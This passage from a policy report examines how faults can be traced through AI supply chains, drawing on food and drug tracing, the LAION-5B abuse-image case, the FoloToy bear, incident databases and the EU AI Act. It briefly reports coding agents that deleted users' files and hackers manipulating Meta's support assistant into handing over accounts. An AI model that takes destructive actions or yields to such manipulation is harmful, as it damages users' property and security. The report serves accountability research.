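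Even if the FDA settled that question, it would still have to find out whether the grower had tested its water, whether the processor's checks met the usual standard, and what each knew about the risk. Tracing records contain only dates, places and quantities, so regulators learn these things from inspections. In the cheese case, a court ordered the manufacturer in October 2024 to correct its practices and obtain the FDA's approval before resuming operations. The order protected future customers but did not decide who should compensate the people who had already fallen ill.

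Tracing records can still be valuable evidence in a claim for compensation. They can link a patient's meal to a supplier she has never heard of and clear a business that had no part in the harm. For instance, some Taco Bell restaurants in the affected states bought their lettuce from a different supplier. But whether a supplier has to pay depends on liability law, which has its own rules about defects, carelessness and warnings. In the United States, for example, a drug manufacturer can usually warn the doctor instead of the patient.

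## How much of food and drug tracing can be applied to AI?

Food and drug companies keep fairly simple records of what they received, what they did to it and where they sent it. The companies in an AI deployment chain could record the same facts, and each of the main tools used by food and drug regulators has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Food and drugs | AI | In the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
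| Lot code | Version number | B's medical model, version 4 |
| Processing or mixing | Fine-tuning or merging a model, or changing a prompt, filter or document index | B records that version 4 came from A's model of 10 June |
| Supplier record | Source of each model, dataset and tool | C records that its model came from B |
| Recall | Withdrawal of a version | A stops running the 10 June model and tells B |
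| Side-effect report | Incident report | The customer's doctor reports the overdose and the chatbot's version |

A version number can be more informative than a lot code. One lettuce in a lot may carry a parasite while the next is clean, but every exact copy of a model has the same weights, so a fault in one copy is in all of them. This works only if companies assign a new number after every change that could affect the answers, including compressing the weights and editing a system prompt. C's software could number a prompt every time someone saved it, which would be easier than printing new labels for each lot, as a salad factory has to do.

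Incident reports could also be more precise than side-effect reports, which often lack a batch number, because C could show a reference number with every answer. But this would only help people who see the product. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, points out that organisations often use the AI systems they buy on other people. A job applicant may not know that software ranked her, whereas a patient knows that she took a medicine.

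### One step back and one step forward from the pharmacy

If the EU's food rule applied to all four companies, an investigator could start at D, the pharmacy, whose records would list C. C's records would list B, along with the publisher of the leaflets and the supplier of the drug interaction checker. B's records would list A and the publishers of its medical texts. If each company answered within 24 hours, as the American food rule normally requires, the investigator would know about A within three days.

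The investigator could then work forwards. C could list the other pharmacies that use its chatbot, and B could list the other app makers that use its model. All of them could receive a warning before anyone knew which company had caused the fault.

But the investigator still wouldn't know which version of B's model had answered the customer, what prompt C had given it or which leaflet the software had retrieved. If C used two suppliers' models, its records might not show which one had handled her question. The bakery that buys flour from three mills has the same problem, and the American solution would work here too. Each company would pass on a version code and record which versions went into its own product. These records would identify only the components. The investigator would still need a substitution test to find out whether B's training or C's prompt had produced the dose, and evidence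 of what each company knew to decide who was at fault.

The rule would work less well if A had published its model's weights. B could still name A, because B chose the model, so the investigator could trace the fault back to A. But A might not know who B or the model's other users were, in which case the investigator couldn't get a list of other products that might share the fault. Many people who adapt open models are hobbyists, and a rule written for businesses might not apply to them.

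### Proposals to borrow the rules

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests adapting the food rule directly. Regulators could require anyone who modifies a foundation model to keep records of the original model and of the changes, so that after a serious incident they could trace the product back to the underlying model. The proposal covers only tracing backward, and the paper does not specify what the records should contain.

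The same paper uses chemicals regulation as a model for the step forward. EU law requires companies that sell certain ingredients for explosives to check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. Model developers could similarly vet customers who want to make significant changes to a model. These checks would be meant to prevent misuse, but they would also give A a list of fine-tuners to warn.

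Williams and colleagues also sketch a register of modified models. A fine-tuner would tell an authority which model it had changed, how it had changed it and what it planned to do with the result. It would have to register only if the original model was already regulated and the fine-tuner either had knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had other reason to think the risk might be unacceptable. B, which trained on medical texts in good faith, would probably not have to register. That is reasonable for a register meant to catch extreme risks, and it spares thousands of small companies the paperwork, but the register would be of little use for tracing a wrong dose.

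Drug law offers a way to decide which changes need attention. In the EU and the UK, a manufacturer can notify the regulator of minor changes to an approved medicine, but needs approval before making major changes that could affect safety, quality or efficacy. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar process for foundation models if regulators ever have to approve them. But it is hard to tell which changes are minor. In the invented test results given earlier, C's system prompt tripled the rate of dangerous answers from B's model, even though an instruction to be brief is only a few words long.

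In the United States, a company that makes an ingredient for other firms' medicines can describe its manufacturing process to the FDA in a drug master file. The supplier can let the FDA consult the file when reviewing a customer's medicine, without showing the customer the confidential parts. The AI Now Institute suggests that these files may be a useful example for regulating foundation models. A could file a description of its training data with a regulator, which could check it after an overdose without revealing A's secrets to B or C.

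This would solve a real problem, but it depends on a power that AI regulators mostly lack. Ingredient suppliers have a reason to file because their customers can't sell a new medicine without the FDA's approval. An earlier AI Now Institute memo, based on a discussion among experts on the FDA and AI, notes that AI companies face no equivalent requirement. It also concludes that FDA-style checks suit finished applications better than foundation models, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might cause. The memo says developers should at least have to document their models and training data so that others can assess the applications.

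*Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) proposes relying on shared records instead of a regulator's files. These "unified model records" would let software follow a model's dependencies on other models and datasets. Such a registry could be much broader than the one Williams and colleagues describe, but it would include only what developers chose or were required to enter.

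### Contaminants and harmful tendencies

A harmful tendency in a model may appear only in some uses, whereas a laboratory can find Listeria in cheese without knowing who will eat it or what they will eat with it. B's model could pass a test with a plain prompt and still be dangerous with C's prompt, while another company's prompt might remove the danger almost entirely. A certificate that B's model was "free of dangerous doses" would therefore mean little unless it named the product in which the model was tested.

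Some capabilities are easier to measure in the model itself. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, describes a way to check whether a model can produce illegal material without asking it to produce any. This is useful when producing the test output would be a crime. But the method tests for a capability the tester has already thought of, and it wouldn't reveal that a model gives wrong doses when it has to be brief.

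Models with several parents are a relatively small problem for tracing, because a company that merges three models could list all three, as the salad factory lists its lots. Tracing is harder when the ingredients have long histories. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) followed questions from a mathematics test into one training dataset, from there into a second and then into a third. A developer who used the third dataset could truthfully name its direct source and still not know that it contained the test questions.

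### Recalling a model

A hosted model is easier to withdraw than food. After a food recall, every shop has to clear its shelves and every customer has to hear about it. If A runs the model on its own servers, it can replace the faulty version without knowing who C's users are, and they will get the new one with their next question. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew within days an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

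But the replacement is a different product and may have its own faults. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an app maker can restore its own earlier prompts and filters but not a model that the developer no longer offers. C may have tuned its high-dose filter to how the old model writes numbers, so the filter could miss doses that the new model writes differently. A would need to warn C before the change if possible, and keep a sealed copy of the old version so investigators could still test it.

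Replacing A's original model also wouldn't repair B's, because fine-tuning produces a separate set of weights. A can switch off B's model if A hosts it, but to replace it, B would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected original, which costs more than remaking a batch of recalled food.

Published weights can't be recalled. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, its users downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. According to 404 Media, hundreds of people joined a chat group where members organised this. Removing a model from one site can make it harder to find, but it doesn't remove the copies on people's computers.

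### The LAION-5B case

The largest attempt so far to trace a fault forward from training data began with the image dataset LAION-5B. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled it as a list of about 5.8 billion web links with captions. Developers used the links to download the images.

Several organisations then built an image generator from it. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child safety charity Thorn, describes their roles. Hugging Face and Stability AI funded the dataset. Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, building on its work with a research group at a Munich university. Stability AI provided the computing power.

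*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) explains how the Stanford Internet Observatory found the images of child sexual abuse that it reported in December 2023. The team mainly compared digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with databases of known abuse images, so the researchers did not have to look at them. They found more than 3,200 suspected images, according to Fortune (2023), and outside organisations confirmed 1,008, or about one in every 5.8 million links in the dataset.

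Tracing the images to their sources worked fairly well, because the dataset consisted of web addresses. The researchers reported the addresses to child protection organisations, which could seek the images' removal. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist and could have acted earlier if Stanford had contacted it directly. But LAION already knew its filters might have missed something. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* quotes LAION's lead engineer telling a researcher that there was "no guarantee" they had caught every illegal link.

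Tracing the dataset forward was much harder. LAION posted a notice urging users to delete or clean their copies. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that cleaning an open dataset or stopping its distribution is difficult when no central authority hosts the images. The full report had recommended withdrawing models trained on the data where feasible, but no one had a list of them.

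People knew about some of the affected models, including Stable Diffusion and PLIP, because the developers had named their training data. PLIP matches medical images with text and doesn't generate images, but *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* warns that such a model may still retain traces of its training images and pass them on to models built from it. When Thorn asked companies why they hadn't removed the affected models, one of the main reasons they gave was that they didn't know which models were affected.

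Even Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best-known descendant, stayed online for eight months. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people downloaded it from Hugging Face more than six million times in one month that summer. The model disappeared from the site after two AI safety experts asked why it was still there. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model, and Runway did not respond to questions. Thorn thinks Runway probably took it down. Stability AI said it had neither released nor maintained that version.

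Civitai kept offering the model, along with hundreds of others derived from it. A spokesperson told the two experts that the company did not know about the training data, although the description on a surviving Hugging Face copy lists LAION-5B as training data. A record of the model's lineage existed, but no one was required to read it or act on it.

Other users soon put the model back on Hugging Face. One archive, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes its file as identical to the one Runway had removed. In April 2025, the listing for another copy showed a figure of 3.77 million, apparently its downloads over the previous month. A copy was still online in August 2026.

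The dataset itself was easier to repair. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing its records with more than 16 million fingerprints from child protection organisations. It removed 2,236 suspect links, probably including many that no longer worked. It also removed about 65 million others that its filters had flagged, most of them harmless. Anyone with an old copy can compare the two lists and delete whatever is missing from the new one, without learning which links led to illegal images. Users must now state their affiliation before downloading the dataset, which should make them easier to contact if someone finds another fault.

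Cleaning the list didn't change any model that had already learned from it. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, says the abuse images probably influenced those models but did not necessarily have a drastic effect. Thorn explains that a model can also produce abuse images by combining what it has learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. Withdrawing every model descended from LAION-5B would therefore not have ended the abuse. It would still have been right to try, because repeated copies of an image can make a model more likely to reproduce a particular victim. The IWF, a British charity that finds and removes such material, identified more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but this total doesn't show which models made them.

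In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported finding abuse images in another dataset, NudeNet, and recommended that distributors of datasets and models give users a way to report illegal content. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that xAI trained its Grok chatbot on such material. Outsiders can't check this kind of allegation the way Thiel did unless the developer reveals its training data.

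Developers may have become less willing to name their data sources. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that Stability AI named LAION as the source for early versions of Stable Diffusion but described the data for a 2024 version only as a "wide variety", including synthetic and filtered public data. The paper suggests that the scrutiny of LAION may be one reason. If so, the LAION scandal made later problems harder to trace, which is a good argument for requiring the same records from everyone.

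### Which parts to copy

Version codes and supplier records are the best parts of food and drug tracing to copy, because they require only facts that each company should already have. For example, the developers who trained models on LAION-5B knew they had used it. Incident reports that include a version number would also take little effort, at least for products whose users know they are dealing with AI.

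Customer records need more adaptation. A company that sells access to a hosted model has a list of its customers, but the publisher of an open model would have to ask for contact details before each download, as LAION now does. Some people would give false details or pass copies to others, so the publisher could use the list to send warnings but not to prove that everyone had received one. The rules on processing would have to cover prompts and filters as well as weights. Recall rules for hosted models would have to make companies keep the old version, whereas food companies normally destroy what they recall.

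Neither laboratory-style testing nor recall works for an open model whose later uses nobody can predict. Recall works for lettuce partly because lettuce rots, so even a bag that nobody returns is soon harmless, whereas a published model lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. Checks therefore have to happen before publication. The AI Now Institute similarly thinks the FDA has the most power over drug companies before a drug goes on sale. For image datasets, LAION now recommends comparing the links and images with child protection organisations' lists of known abuse material, because filters alone had not been reliable enough.

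## What do incident reports reveal about who was responsible?

Most public evidence about AI failures comes from journalists and campaigners, because companies rarely publish their own reports. Three databases collect this evidence and label the organisations involved. Their entries can show who sold a product and who reacted when it failed, but they seldom show which layer of the product caused the harm.

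### The FoloToy bear

In November 2025, the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer group, published tests of four AI toys. One was Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker. OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports that the bear explained how to find and light matches and discussed sex in depth. According to AFP, when the researchers brought up "kink", the bear went into detail and asked about the user's preferences.

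FoloToy had built the bear on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. Within days of PIRG's report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules against endangering or sexualising children. FoloToy told PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products and was auditing them for safety, according to Notebookcheck's *ChuckyGPT AI teddy bear for toddlers gives dangerous answers*. AFP later found a statement on FoloToy's website that the bear ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

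PIRG, a consumer group, found the fault, OpenAI cut off the toymaker's access to its models, and the toymaker switched to another supplier. OpenAI says in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* that it monitors how developers use its models and enforces its rules. But it suspended the toymaker after PIRG's report, so its monitoring had apparently either missed the fault or not led the company to act.

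The cause of the bear's answers is much less clear. The news coverage doesn't reveal FoloToy's system prompt or filters, or how GPT-4o would have answered without them. Gizmodo's *AI-Powered Teddy Bear Caught Talking About Sexual Fetishes* adds that the bear used several companies' models, so GPT-4o may not have produced every bad answer. A substitution test could have helped separate these causes, but the suspension made one harder for FoloToy to run because it could no longer send its prompt to OpenAI's model. OpenAI had good reason to act quickly, but it could have protected children just as well by blocking the toys while letting FoloToy's engineers keep a test account.

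### How the databases assign roles

Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that companies would learn from each other's failures as airlines do. People submit news articles, court filings and other documents, and editors group those about the same event into one incident. The editors then name the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. It defines a developer as whoever built, trained, supplied or materially produced the technology, and a deployer as whoever selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used it. Editors must not assume that a chatbot came from OpenAI just because many chatbots do. Entries record allegations and are not rulings on whether those allegations are true.

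Editors also choose the entries in the AIAAIC Repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) compared how the databases then described an incident. The AI Incident Database had separate fields for the system's developer and the party responsible for it, while AIAAIC had a single field for "Operator(s)". An entry with only that field could name FoloToy and leave out OpenAI.

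The third database is largely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a service processing more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models pick out the events in which AI caused harm or could plausibly have done so. Another model then summarises and labels each event, using three articles about it. The labels the OECD names include the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the country, but not the developer or the deployer.

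The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. This is a serious weakness for tracing, because the first articles usually name the product, but finding out who supplied its parts can take months. If an investigator found in the spring that B had fine-tuned the pharmacy chatbot, the original November entry would probably never mention B.

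The databases' definitions also affect who gets counted. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, both OpenAI and FoloToy could be developers of the bear. Under the EU's AI Act, FoloToy would be the provider, because it sold the bear under its own name, and OpenAI would be the supplier of a component. There might be no deployer, because the Act excludes people who use a product privately, such as a family at home. A table of incidents by developer could therefore list the bear under OpenAI or not, depending on which definition it used.

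The bear case might not qualify as an incident. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude errors that occur only in testing, and the conversations PIRG described were its own researchers' tests. Editors can record such cases as "issues", meaning harms that have not yet happened or that nobody has detected. The distinction is sensible for counting injuries, but it could exclude cases like this one, in which outsiders found a fault early and the companies' reactions are public.

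"Deployer" is the harder label to apply consistently, because someone who runs an agent that deletes their own files is both a deployer and a person harmed. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page shows that editors labelled users as deployers in a case where Anthropic's Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 project files, but as the people harmed in a case where an OpenAI agent reportedly deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory.

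### What 9,001 incidents show

For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged the three databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. About two-thirds came from the OECD's monitor. To find out whether companies had warned their investors about such harms, the researchers first had to identify the companies involved.

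Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read each record and the articles it cited, then identify the provider and the deployer under the AI Act's definitions, rather than relying on the databases' own labels. Some of the resulting labels differ from the databases'. For example, in April 2026, hackers began tricking Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. The AI Incident Database lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers, because the hackers intentionally used the assistant. Allmendinger and colleagues list only Meta, as both provider and deployer. Their label is more useful for deciding who should have secured the assistant, though it leaves out who attacked it.

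The researchers checked the labels by having a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently code a tenth of the incidents in three runs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers but only 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers.

One likely reason is that a product usually carries its provider's name, while who counts as the deployer can depend on details that a news story leaves out. For example, the coding rules treat someone who makes a deepfake to harass a former partner as a private user, but someone who makes one to scam people for money as a deployer, and an article may not give the motive. Two Claude models could also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would overstate their accuracy. A human coder agreed closely with the larger model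 on 100 incidents (kappa 0.92), but that figure combines all the labels.

The paper does not report how often the provider and the deployer were different organisations, although its published data labels both roles. A count of those cases would be a poor measure of how often companies share a product, because it would include at least one case in which no business had built a product on another's model. In that case, Stanford researchers tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and found error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The coders listed the five companies as providers and the researchers as deployers, because the researchers had used the systems.

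The paper gives a rough idea of how many incidents involve a supplier further upstream. Its main analysis covers 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. When the researchers also counted companies that had supplied a component, such as a general-purpose model, they found only 53 more incidents.

This almost certainly understates how often such suppliers are involved. The researchers could add an incident only if the supplier filed with the SEC, and OpenAI did not. The paper links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample except Alphabet, Google's owner. The researchers also relied on the articles to mention a supplier, and journalists may never learn its name.

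An accident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey shows how a supplier can be missing from the record. In December 2018, an automated machine punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The record lists Amazon as the deployer, but the coders marked the provider as unknown because the articles did not identify the machine's maker. A reader can't tell whether the maker had warned Amazon about pressurised cans, or whether other warehouses used the same machine.

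Incident reports often don't identify the companies involved. According to an older page of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the developer was unknown in almost half of reported incidents. Of the 3,828 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues classed as malicious use, 1,706 had no named provider or deployer. Some of these gaps are unavoidable. For example, a victim who receives a cloned voice message has no way to tell which program made it.

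### What companies report themselves

Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their SEC filings. These filings are for investors, so the figure would miss an apology on a company's website or a confidential report to a regulator. One bad chatbot answer may also be too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet, so leaving it out doesn't necessarily break any rule.

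Deployers also seem to warn of fewer risks in their filings than providers do. A company's filings had already mentioned the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents where it provided the system, 38% where it both provided and deployed it, and 24% where it only deployed it. This fits the idea that deployers know less about the risks in what they buy. But the gap could also reflect which companies are in each group. Tesla, for example, had warned of the relevant risk in 93% of its incidents, and it probably counts mainly as a provider because most people who drive its cars are private users.

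McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames the lack of voluntary reports mainly on companies' fear that their records will be used against them in court. Many therefore keep less explicit records, such as bug reports and user complaints. McGregor suggests that their lawyers should turn what they learn into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make each company's own product safer but would do little for the rest of the chain. If C added a filter after an overdose without reporting it, the other companies using B's model would not know they needed one.

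When companies do act, it is often because outsiders pressed them to. Allmendinger and colleagues cite Cruise, which recalled the software of all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in 2023, and Snap, which added safeguards to its chatbot. They attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. FoloToy's audit fits the same pattern.

### Who has to report an incident

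The EU, California and New York have passed laws that will require some companies to report the most serious incidents.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days in most cases, 10 days for a death |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
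| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developer of frontier models | State of New York | 72 hours |

Under the AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, even if the deadline is later. It doesn't have to find out first which layer was at fault, which is sensible because a substitution test could take longer than 15 days. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider and then the authorities. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

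Article 73 does not expressly require the report to name the company that supplied the underlying model. An authority can ask during its investigation, but only if it realises another company was involved. The American laws have the opposite gap, because they apply to model developers, not downstream companies. California asks for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not ask who built the product through which the harm occurred.

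The American laws also cover very few events. Under SB 53, reportable incidents include a developer losing control of a frontier model in a way that kills or injures someone. One customer's overdose after a wrong answer about painkillers would probably not qualify, so A would have nothing to report in California. In the EU, if the pharmacy's chatbot counted as high-risk, its provider would have to report the overdose. A and B might still not learn of it unless the provider or the authority contacted them.

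The public might not see incident reports, because the AI Act requires companies to report only to the authorities, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out. Compulsory reporting could therefore inform regulators without improving the three databases. McGregor adds that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such data on a large scale does not yet exist. Under H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, the government would define the main terms and look for a way to set up federal reporting.

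A reporting system could also accept information from people outside the companies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems in which users, victims and others who know of an incident can inform the institutions that oversee AI. In the pharmacy case, the customer's doctor could report the overdose without knowing that A or B existed. A regulator that received three similar reports about three different chatbots could then look for a common supplier, as the FDA does with contaminated food.

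### Famous brands and missing versions

Until such reports exist, the databases mostly reflect what journalists choose to cover. Atherton and McGregor warn that the databases probably over-represent rich countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and stories in English, and miss harms inside private organisations. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compared with SEC filings, partly because these companies have so many products and users.

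A company with more recorded incidents does not necessarily have a more dangerous product. Suppose one chatbot has 500 million users and 100 recorded incidents, while another has one million users and ten incidents. The second has 50 times as many incidents per user. Incident databases don't record how many people use each product, so nobody can calculate these rates from them alone.

Fame may also distort who gets blamed within a chain. Notebookcheck reports that some internet users nicknamed the FoloToy bear "ChuckyGPT", combining the names of a murderous horror-film doll and OpenAI's chatbot. The nickname works because people recognise OpenAI's product, whereas they wouldn't have recognised FoloToy's name. If journalists also focus on names people recognise, they will mention a well-known model developer when its customers make mistakes, but rarely mention a little-known fine-tuner like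 B even when the mistake is its own.

The records also rarely identify a product precisely enough to trace a fault. Atherton and McGregor caution researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026. Kumma, for example, kept its name when FoloToy changed the model behind it. Without a version and a date, an investigator could not tell whether a complaint about the bear concerned OpenAI's model or a model on Coze.

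*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, explains that editors who work from public reports often can't learn a system's exact weights or configuration, or establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Compulsory reporting would not completely solve this, because a company's logs may be inadequate or may have been destroyed. One classification scheme used with the database marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". The same labels could be used for the parties in a chain. An entry for the bear could list FoloToy as its known seller, GPT-4o as a known component, and FoloToy's system prompt as a potential cause until someone had tested it.

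## Which party carries the safety duties under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act assigns safety duties to companies according to their role in the chain, regardless of which one later turns out to have caused a harm. A regulator who heard about the pharmacy customer's overdose could therefore tell which company to question without waiting for a substitution test. EU legislators postponed many of these duties in July 2026, so they will not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

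### Who counts as a provider

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. The law firm CMS's guide *General-purpose AI models* explains that a model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Each can have its own provider, broadly the company that markets it under its own name. A is therefore the provider of a model, and C is the provider of a system if it sells the chatbot under C's name. Teichmann explains that a deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional capacity. D fits that description, but it has also put its brand on the chatbot, which can change its role.

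Most of the duties concern high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its purpose appears on a list covering eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product.

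The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and ensure it is accurate and robust. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. The deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, train its staff, oversee the system, monitor how well it works, keep logs and stop using it if it poses a risk.

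The pharmacy's chatbot does not clearly belong to any of the eight areas. It would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. That could depend on whether C presents it as a source of personal dosing advice. If it didn't count, neither C nor D would have the duties just described. The discussion below assumes that it does count.

### How the role moves down the chain

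The official text of the Act, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, describes three ways another company can take over as provider of a high-risk system. The company can put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, make a substantial modification to such a system, or give an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An employer would do the last of these by turning a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants.

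D's logo alone would therefore make D the provider, unless its contract with C allocates the duties differently. This puts the heaviest duties on the company that knows least about the model. But D is the pharmacy whose name the customer trusts, and it can refuse to offer the chatbot until C supplies the evidence D needs.

Substantial modification is harder to recognise than rebranding. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a change is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee or plan for it, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. The same change can therefore be substantial for one product and routine for another, depending on what the first provider wrote down. Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. A broad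 initial assessment takes more work but leaves room for later changes, while a narrow one makes it more likely that a customer who adapts the system will have to repeat the assessment.

Once a new company takes over, the first provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it must still help its successor. Shortly before the July amendments, Schnurr noted that nobody had determined how much help this meant. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law containing those amendments, partly settles this. The first provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine.

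If C's tests had shown that its high-dose filter missed amounts written in words, C would have to tell D. But the Act also protects trade secrets, and it has no rule for how C should describe a fault if the description would reveal a secret.

The first provider can also avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. C could hardly do this, because its chatbot was high-risk from the start, but the seller of a general office assistant could. An employer that used the assistant to rank applicants anyway would have all of a provider's duties and no right to this help. That is fair to a seller whose terms the employer ignored, but if most sellers added such a statement, the duty would no longer cover many of the systems where help is most needed.

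Schnurr asks where a seller must put this statement and whether the seller must also block high-risk uses technically. It is also unclear whether a seller that has ruled out high-risk use is exempt from a separate rule that requires written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their component suppliers.

### What model developers must tell the companies downstream

A supplies a model rather than a finished system, so its main duties come from Article 53. A must keep technical documentation up to date, make information available to companies that build systems on its model, and give documents to regulators on request. According to Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025), these duties exist because a single model can end up in a wide range of products, whose makers need to understand the model to build it in properly and meet their own duties under the Act.

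This would help C more than D. The information is for companies that provide systems, so a pharmacy that only deployed a chatbot would have to rely on C's instructions. The information also describes A's model in general. A could use it to warn C that the model makes mistakes with numbers, but not that it makes more of them after B's training and under C's prompt, because A has never tested that combination.

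The Act relaxes some of these duties for open models. Teichmann explains this by saying that developers give up direct control over how others use their models when they publish the weights. This is a good reason not to hold developers responsible for every later use, but a weaker reason to excuse them from describing the model.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Because B has changed A's model, the Act may treat B as the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm that the Act associates with the most powerful models). The guidelines include a rough test based on computation. According to CMS, a fine-tuner will generally count as a provider if its training used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

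Suppose that A's model has 100 billion weights and took 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). If B trained the whole model on a billion tokens of medical text, perhaps 1,500 thick textbooks' worth, it would use about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. B would have to do almost 17,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

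If B does not know how much computation A used, it can instead use a third of 10²³ operations, the amount at which the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk. These thresholds are partly a matter of convention. A draft of the guidelines suggested 10²² for general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

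Computation is a useful measure mainly because B can estimate it before training starts. A lot of extra training is also more likely to turn a model into something new. Even above the threshold, B would be responsible only for its own changes. It could add a description of its new data and methods to A's documentation instead of writing everything again.

But B can do a lot of damage with a small amount of training. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, ordinary instructions weakened models' safety training, and a few thousand examples of flawed code caused misaligned answers. Training runs like these would normally use far less than a third of the original model's training computation. The computing threshold is only indicative, so a regulator could still argue that such a model had changed significantly, but a model that has lost some of its warnings hasn't obviously gained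 generality or capabilities.

If B supplies only a model to C and stays below the threshold, it is therefore not the provider of a new model or of a system under the Act. Its main duties would then come from the written agreement that the Act requires between B and the provider of the high-risk chatbot.

Teichmann suggests that the threshold could depend on how much the fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour. That would track the danger more closely, but B would have to test its model thoroughly to find out whether the rule applied. A much lower computing threshold would be simpler but would burden thousands of small companies and hobbyists who make harmless changes. The Commission's version is defensible as a rule about who must write documentation, as long as it isn't treated as a test of whether fine-tuning is safe.

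Companies that modify a model only for internal use are usually exempt from the duties of a model provider, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Schnurr warns that companies can easily lose the exemption, because a model first used internally may later support a service for customers.

### Schnurr's cases

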